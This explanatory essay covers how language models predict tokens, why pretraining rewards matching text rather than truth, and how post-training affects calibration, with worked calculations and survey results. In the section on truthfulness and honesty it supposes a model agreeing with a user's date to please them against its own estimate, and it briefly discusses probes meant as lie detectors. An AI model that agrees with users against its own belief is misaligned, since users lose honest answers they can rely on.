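# Are a language model's next-token predictions accurate, and what training makes it prefer factual sources?

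## What does a pretrained language model predict?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned these probabilities from trillions of words, mostly from the web. Developers build such a chatbot in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict how existing text continues, and the result is a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

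Many people now use AI assistants to look up facts, so it matters whether their answers are true. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by careful writers, careless writers and liars alike, and does not directly train it to be truthful. Base models still learn a great many facts, and developers have tried several kinds of training to make models state those facts without repeating the errors in the text. To judge these methods, we need a fairly exact idea of what a pretrained model predicts.

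### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability between 0 and 1 of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary and gives most of them a probability close to zero.

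Suppose the next word is "all". The model then computes a fresh distribution for the longer passage, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The two words together therefore have a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for text of any length. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, define a language model as a probability distribution over finite strings of words or word pieces, and the probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities:

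p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The upright bar means "given". Such products shrink fast. If twenty tokens each have a probability of one half, the product is about one in a million. An ordinary sentence is therefore improbable as a whole, and its low probability is not evidence that it is false.

Sampling turns these predictions into new text. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the passage, computes the next distribution and draws again. With the textbook's numbers, it would write "all" in about 44 runs out of 100 and "the" in about 33. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by taking the most probable token every time.

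A language model can answer questions just by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the model a question asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". The most probable next token should be "Charles", and then "Darwin", because similar text usually continues that way.

### The cross-entropy loss

Training begins with a network whose predictions are worthless and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it so as to lower a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. For a single position in the text the penalty is

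loss = −ln p(the token that came next)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. If the model had given the token that came next a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. If it had given that token only 0.1, the loss is 2.30 nats. Complete certainty in the right token costs nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average over all the tokens in the corpus.

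A prediction is "right" here if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a model has processed the words "Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in" and gives 0.8 to 1859 and 0.1 to 1869 (treating a year, for simplicity, as one token). If the page has the correct date, the loss is 0.22. If the page mistakenly has 1869, the loss is 2.30, and the resulting adjustment makes 1869 more probable in that context. The book did come out in 1859, but neither loss depends on that fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no "true/false" labels, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

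The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Wagner and Abend call a model an ideal estimator if it completely recovers the distribution that generated its data. If nine pages in ten gave the year as 1859 and one gave 1869, and the preceding words didn't indicate which date would follow, an ideal estimator would assign a probability of 0.9 to 1859, the true date, and 0.1 to 1869.

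This training still teaches a model a great deal about the world. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences with the last word or name missing, including "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model that predicts "2" and "Virginia Woolf" lowers its loss, and it can hardly do so reliably without storing the facts in some form. Their list also includes "The professor said that he". They note that a model might learn from enough sentences like this to associate professors only with male pronouns. Both kinds of learning lower the loss, so what a model learns depends heavily on the text it is trained on.

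### What pretraining text consists of

Many developers release a model without its pretraining data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, source by source.

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
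| Program code | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus comes from the general web. Encyclopedia articles supply about one token in 2,400, and academic documents supply a much larger share than that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that training corpora inevitably contain "errors and half-truths". Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024 and its encyclopedia articles only to March 2023, so a model may also learn sentences that were true when written but have since become false.

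Ettinger and colleagues filtered their web data before training on it. They started with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left about 39 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

A small classifier then scored the quality of each remaining page so that the team could use more of the high-scoring text. Its examples of good text were instructions with answers, conversations with chatbots, and plain-language explanations from an online forum, while its examples of poor text came from an ordinary web collection. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. Such pages may well be correct more often, but a fluent, mistaken explanation could presumably score well too, and none of these steps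 checks a page's claims against evidence.

Correct answers did influence the mix of training data. To decide how much of each source and topic to include, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and measured how much probability each model gave to the reference answers in a set of benchmark tasks. They then chose the mixture they predicted would do best, within limits on how often any text could repeat. A topic that helped models predict correct answers could thus get a larger share. But the method weighted whole sources and topics, so it could not distinguish an accurate page from an inaccurate one on the same subject.

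### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually combines three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training, with the same cross-entropy loss, on example prompts together with the responses that developers want.
- Preference training shifts the model towards the kind of response that people prefer, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.
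- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives the model problems, in mathematics or programming for instance, and rewards it when an automatic check finds the answer correct.

Ettinger and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning to the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before it answers. Base training took about 47 days for the larger of their two model sizes, and post-training took about 9.

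The phases are less distinct than their names suggest. Near the end of base training, Ettinger and colleagues ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A recent base model may therefore have learned from a fair amount of assistant-style text before post-training begins, even though it has only been trained to predict the next token.

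Base models and assistants respond quite differently to the same factual question. In 2026 lecture slides from the University of Washington, a base model receives the question "What is 2+2?" and a cue that an answer should follow. It writes "Four", correctly adds that the derivative is 0, and then writes a new question in Chinese about how fast one would have to move to catch up with light. The post-trained model replies that 2 + 2 equals 4 and stops. Both give the correct sum, but the base model continues because the documents it learned from often follow one question with another.

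*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of slides by Nathan Lambert from the RLHF Book, gives a second example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then named the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona in the same year. All three statements are correct, though only the first was needed to complete the sentence.

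Instruction-tuned models can respond to a passage when the user wants them to continue it. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes two collections of machine-written text, in English and Czech, made by having many models continue existing passages. The base models needed only the opening of each passage, but the instruction-tuned models also had to be asked to continue it in the same style. Without that request, they tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it.

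### Accuracy, hallucination, truthfulness and honesty

Factual accuracy is the share of questions or claims on which a model states what is true. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or admits ignorance. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish errors from abstentions. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50, and another gets 30 right and 70 wrong, both are 30% accurate, but the first would be the better one to rely on. Accuracy also differs from calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

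A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong, though the titles were plausible for a computer scientist. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, for output that has no basis in the training data or the prompt, which excludes a myth that the model repeats from the web. The broader definition includes such myths, so it suits readers who want to know whether a statement is true.

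*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest answers, which match what the speaker believes. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but every document in a model's training text gives the year as 1931, so the model's best estimate is 1931. If the model answers 1931, it is honest but not truthful. If a user insists on 1932 and the model agrees to please the user, while its own estimate is still 1931, its answer is truthful but not honest.

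A machine can be called honest only if something in it can serve as a belief. Friedl and colleagues use the probabilities in a system's internal model of its environment, and count the most probable answer as the honest one. They think even a system with limited knowledge can always be honest, but that requiring it to be truthful may be too demanding. Honesty is much harder to verify than truthfulness. Anyone with access to the bridge's records can check whether an answer of 1931 is true, but developers who cannot interpret a system's internal workings cannot directly check what it believes.

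## Accurate about text, about the world, or about the best answer?

Whether a language model's predictions are accurate depends on what they are compared with. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the distribution of text, the distribution of events in the world, and the single best response to a question. A model that matches one of these exactly will usually fail to match the other two.

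### The biased coin

Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about tossing it mention heads in 75% of cases. A model then has to complete a sentence about how the coin landed.

| Target | Ideal probability of "heads" | Ideal probability of "tails" | Tosses that a sampled answer gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
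| Distribution of text | 0.75 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Distribution of events | 0.60 | 0.40 | 52% |
| Best single response | 1 | 0 | 60% |

The last column shows how often a model would be right if it drew its answer at random from the probabilities in that row. With the true odds, it answers "heads" 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. It answers "tails" the other 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those, so it is right 52% of the time overall (0.36 + 0.16). A model that always answers "heads" is right more often, 60% of the time, but someone who wanted the odds couldn't learn from its answers that tails comes up 40% of the time.

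Wagner and Abend's remedy is to ask the model for the odds, which they call second-order prediction. If the model writes "heads, with a probability of 60%", the most accurate response no longer conflicts with the true distribution, because the answer now states the odds. They don't claim that current models do this well, and how closely either kind of probability matches the facts has to be measured.

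The wording of a prompt can also change what counts as an accurate prediction. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign probabilities to "are", "is" and other continuations roughly in proportion to how often writers use them. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the correct answer is the most common continuation. If that is "are", a good model should give "are" a probability close to 1. This applies to base models too. Text that follows a quiz question mostly comes from people trying to answer it correctly, so a model that imitates such text will tend to give its best answer.

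### How text misreports the world

The distribution of text differs from the distribution of events because writers don't report every event, and don't always report faithfully. Paik and colleagues found in 2021 that language models lean towards describing bananas as green. Wagner and Abend, who cite the finding, presume that this happens because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose that writers mention 900 yellow bananas and 100 green ones, and that they give the colour of 5% of the yellow ones and 80% of the green ones. The text then describes 45 bananas as yellow and 80 as green. When the next word is a colour describing a banana, an ideal estimator of this text gives "green" a probability of 0.64, although only 10% of the bananas are green. Every sentence in the text is true, so removing false pages would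 not fix the problem. A direct question about the usual colour of a banana would probably still get the answer "yellow", because people who answer that question name the usual colour.

Text also differs from the world because people hold false beliefs. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80% believed that the Earth is round, 10% believed that it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced these proportions would tell about one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. Web text is also an unrepresentative sample of opinion, because some groups write far more than others and people like to describe what is unusual. Wagner and Abend would prefer a model to give an estimate based on the evidence, and to describe the range of opinion where that matters.

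It is also hard to read the probability of a sentence as the probability of a claim, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" describe the same event, but a model has to divide its probability between them. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing works for a coin toss, but it is much harder for a paragraph that makes several claims. Even "probably heads" doesn't clearly count as either heads or tails.

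### Why cross-entropy rewards matching the text

Pretraining aims at the first of the three targets, and a short calculation shows how firmly. Suppose that 60% of the texts that answer some question give the true answer and 40% give a popular myth, and that nothing earlier in a text indicates which is coming. Treat each answer as a single token. If the model gives the truth a probability of q and the myth a probability of 1 − q, its average loss in nats is

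average loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

With q = 0.6, this comes to 0.306 + 0.367, or 0.673. Now take a model that is nearly certain of the truth and gives it 0.99, leaving 0.01 for the myth. It loses only 0.010 nats on each text with the true answer, but 4.605 nats on each text with the myth:

0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 4.605 = 1.848

The better-informed model has nearly three times the loss. The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. More generally, the average loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy, here 0.673 nats, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text, and is zero only when they match. For the model that is nearly certain of the truth, the divergence is 1.175 nats. Further training on the same text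 would reduce it by raising the probability the model gives to the myth.

The decoding method then determines what a user reads. If the program samples from the ideal estimator, 40% of its answers repeat the myth. Greedy decoding takes the most probable answer, so it filters out an error only when a minority of texts contain it. Here it would give the truth every time, but if the myth were in 60% of texts, it would give the myth every time.

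The calculation assumes that the preceding words give no clue about whether the source is reliable. Real pages usually contain many clues, since a medical textbook and an advertisement for a miracle cure differ in vocabulary and tone. Experiments with contradictory training data test how well models use such differences. Even with perfect clues, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting the truth in the textbook and the false claim in the advertisement.

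### People and models at next-token prediction

Language models became better than people at predicting text some years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this with a guessing game. Sixty participants worked through passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing the correct one. Across 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 56% on the same collection of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

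Part of the gap may come from the tokens, which are often word fragments that people wouldn't think of as units. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

Guessing the most likely token also differs from pretraining, which scores the whole distribution. A person can't state probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so in another experiment 54 participants compared two at a time. One was the token that came next in the original text, and the other came from a small language model. Participants rated how likely a given token was to be the original by choosing one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. The researchers used these answers to estimate perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, for people and models. A perplexity of 12 means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens.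 People had a higher perplexity than the small GPT-2 models of 2019. This estimate is rough because some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage do badly even if they have a good sense of the language.

Current models are far stronger than any of these, so the gap has presumably grown. The gap is in predicting what a text says, whether or not it is true, so a participant who guessed the right date where the page gave a wrong one would have lost the point. The result also doesn't show that models write better than people. GPT-2 predicted text better than a person but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to cover every plausible one, including details of style that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

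*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may owe some of their lead to storing more general knowledge than any person can, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. That knowledge is relevant to factual accuracy, but the game also scores predictions of punctuation, phrasing and habit, so its score doesn't measure how many facts a model has right.

### Do next-token predictors aim at truth?

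Some philosophers think that a system with this objective has no relation to truth. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was". According to Shanahan, the user is really asking which words are most likely to follow that phrase in the vast body of English text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, though the only fact involved there is the wording of a rhyme. Shanahan concludes that a bare model makes no judgements, and that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words it predicts.

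The rhyme shows that a model can predict words without any knowledge of the world, but not that prediction never draws on such knowledge. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) makes this objection by comparing the model to an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about companies, because she makes a profit by having accurate ones. Similarly, a model might keep track of what is true in order to predict the next token.

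How much a model gains from working out the truth depends on how reliable the text is. Suppose there are many unfamiliar questions, each with two possible answers. A model that can't tell which answer is true gives each a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats. If 95% of texts answer correctly, a model that can tell gives the true answer 0.95 and cuts its loss to 0.199. If 60% do, the loss falls only to 0.673. If just 5% do, the loss falls to 0.199 again, because the model can give 0.95 to the false answer. So a model could track the truth very well and still write falsehoods when false answers are the likely continuation.

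Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some settings reward accurate beliefs and others don't, and they regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Some of the best evidence on their side comes from an experiment described in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to work out whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In learning to predict moves, the model had come to carry information about a board that its training data never described.

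That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms cannot be sensitive to how things are. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves so far completely determine the position, and the position determines which moves are legal. The text of web pages depends much less closely on the facts.

Attempts to find a general representation of truth have been less successful. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the internal activity of Meta's LLaMA 30b as it processed statements with known truth values. One probe was right 83% of the time on scientific statements from outside the training set. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, below chance. It reached only 53% even after they added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the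 training data. The probes had evidently learned to detect a property that correlated with truth in the first set of sentences, such as being commonly believed, or being both true and free of the word "not".

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It used test sets in which truth was inversely related to some other property, and found that many existing probes strongly tracked the other property. One such property was how likely the response was as text, which a sceptic would expect a next-token predictor to represent. These failures mean that nobody has convincingly found a general representation of truth with probes, but models could still have one that a bad probe misses.

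Shanahan has since narrowed the claim. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) rejects the reading that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs, and calls it reasonable to speak of knowledge encoded in a bare model. In Shanahan's view, the word "belief" fits creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water and then change what they say, and it fits a language model better as developers add cameras, web search or the ability to run programs. The Othello result doesn't refute this version of the argument, because a base model on its own can't check anything, so if its training text is wrong about the pot, it can't find out.

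Other philosophers call chatbot output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a chatbot either has no intentions or has only those that come from being designed to produce convincing, human-like text, so it doesn't intend to tell the truth in either case.

This is a fair description of the pretraining objective, but indifference to truth tells us little about accuracy. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature either, and we rely on it because its reading depends on the temperature in a regular way. Those who make the bullshit argument concede that true sentences may be more likely than false ones in human writing, and that a chatbot may therefore beat chance. We have to measure how far it beats chance on a given subject. Their second case also depends on what developers train a system to do, so it can't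 settle the question for a model whose later training rewards correct answers.

### What "accurate" can mean for a base model

A base model can be accurate about text in the literal sense that it predicts the next token well. Pretraining directly reduces its prediction error, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure on pages outside the training data.

One can also reasonably call a base model accurate about a body of facts, for example 90% accurate on capital cities, if someone has tested it on them and checked its answers against the world. The claim should include the prompt and decoding method, because both affect the score. Accuracy on one subject doesn't carry over to subjects people write about less reliably.

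A token probability of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that a statement is true only for kinds of question on which tests have shown that the two agree. Nothing in pretraining justifies calling a base model accurate in the way we call a careful witness accurate, because the model has a lower loss if it repeats an error that everyone else makes, which a careful witness would contradict.

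## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Base models are surprisingly well calibrated when they answer quiz questions, but post-training usually makes their calibration worse.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

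ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the last. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0, and a model that is always certain and always wrong has an ECE of 1.

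Calibration is separate from factual accuracy. A model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 50% confidence, but its confidence won't help anyone pick out the right answers. Another model that is right half the time might give half of its answers 90% confidence and the rest 10%. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is also zero, but it is far more useful because its confidence helps people tell which answers are likely to be right.

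*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness of ECE and adds that the result depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups. The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always has 50% confidence scores 0.25, and the more discriminating one scores 0.09.

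Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements either. Kalai and colleagues have even proved that, under certain conditions, a calibrated base model must make some.

### Confidence in what an answer means

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is simply the probability it gives to the letter of its answer. Open questions are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, get around this by sampling:

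1. They give the model five example questions with answers, then a new question, and draw 50 responses at random according to the model's own probabilities.
2. They group the responses that mean the same. For trivia, another language model extracts the core of each response and judges which ones agree.
3. The largest group's share of the 50 responses is the model's confidence. If 35 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model has 70% confidence in Paris.
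4. They check whether the largest group matches the reference answer, and repeat the procedure for up to 10,000 questions.

The model is calibrated if the largest group is correct on about 70% of the questions where its share is about 70%.

### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Pretraining doesn't explicitly train a model to assess its own answers, so it isn't obvious why its confidence should match how often it is right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should produce this match because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss, and pretraining makes such easy improvements.

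Suppose that on many questions a model puts 70% of its probability on the largest group of answers, but that group is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every wording in the group by 6/7, and that of every other answer by 4/3. The group would then have 60%, and the average loss would fall by about 0.023 nats per question:

(−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3) − (−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.696 − 0.673

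Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any helpful adjustment that is easy for the network to learn.

A model can easily learn an adjustment only if it can work out when to apply it. The adjustment concerns whole answers, but the model produces one token at a time. If the response is going to be "The capital of France is Paris", the model has to adjust its probabilities from "The" onwards, so it has to estimate how likely it is to end up at Paris. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it can't identify the correct one.

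The argument also depends on the cross-entropy loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so it could preserve calibration. RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers optimize other objectives, so the argument doesn't apply to them, and models trained with them may or may not be calibrated.

### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two sets of questions covered trivia and other facts, and two covered mathematics. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought).

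Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The calibration errors below, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, are for three base models on mostly competition-level mathematics problems.

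| Base model | Word or phrase | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

A model that has to answer competition problems immediately will presumably get most of them wrong, but its sampled answers disagree with one another about as much as its low accuracy warrants.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain that chain of thought breaks the calibration because a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. With chain of thought, the base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 make assorted mistakes, the confidence is only 60%, though the most common answer is correct.

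To test the condition more directly, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was poor in those cases too. This is good evidence for the condition, though it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

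Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Mistral Large, for example, had calibration errors between 0.185 and 0.310 on the competition problems. To see which stage of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and another that had DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

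*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-4B: supervised fine-tuning gave good calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning made it worse. But for trivia, the DPO data paired each correct answer with an empty response, so the model had no examples of wrong answers to avoid. More typical preference data might have had a different effect.

Supervised fine-tuning may also hurt calibration. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a related skill, drawing random answers in requested proportions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the base version of OLMo-2 missed the target by 0.236. The gap grew to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

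Base models are also less well calibrated over long passages than over short answers. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' uncertainty while writing with their loss on human text. The two should match, but the uncertainty rose as the models wrote more, because they were building on their own slightly odd text. Larger models were hardly better calibrated when continuing encyclopedia articles or stories. Instruction tuning reduced the models' uncertainty but raised their loss on human text.

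### Does post-training still harm calibration?

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, the best-known early evidence, found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF made its calibration worse. Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with fairly small open models.

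Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each instruction-tuned model both with and without its chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. These are the calibration errors, counting the probabilities of all four options:

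| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in all six, although their accuracy rose by almost five percentage points on average. The training itself caused most of the decline in calibration, and the template caused a little.

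The damage to calibration looks greater on open trivia questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models on 22,267 such questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.018, and the instruction-tuned version had an ECE of 0.262. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so it partly reflects wording. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points across the five pairs, which would have raised ECE even if confidence had stayed the same.

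Huang and colleagues attribute most of the extra confident errors to the change in the models' weights. But in a separate comparison of three models, removing the chat template eliminated 47% to 83% of the instruction-tuned versions' confident errors. Without the template, those versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so both the training and the template matter. The template had a much larger effect here than it did on MMLU.

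Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a more mixed record. A reward that depends only on correctness gives a wrong answer zero whether the model was certain or guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of this training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models and found the most overconfidence with the correctness-only reward. But this training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise, yet in its results ordinary training of this kind reduced a Llama model's average calibration error from 0.107 to 0.073.

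An overconfident model's probabilities can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one is miscalibrated, but a user could separate the right answers from the wrong ones by confidence alone. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. Most were overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated, but they more reliably gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

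Huang and colleagues got a much worse result when they used agreement between repeated samples to separate right answers from wrong ones. The equivalent figure was 78% for base models and 51% for instruction-tuned ones. When they re-asked the questions that the instruction-tuned models had confidently got wrong, ten times each, the models repeated 68% of the errors identically, so repeating a question is a poor way to check an assistant's answer.

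### Restoring calibration

The simplest way to correct a model's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a fixed number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 95% and 5% to about 81% and 19%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Choosing the temperature normally requires questions with known answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model instead. Where the base and post-trained models process a question similarly, the method fits the temperature so that their probabilities match. Where they diverge sharply, matching probabilities could make the post-trained model underconfident in an answer that differs from the base model's, so the method relies more on matching how gradually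 the two models settle on an answer from layer to layer. On multiple-choice questions, it cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.015 for a temperature fitted to known answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE fell from 0.238 to 0.052.

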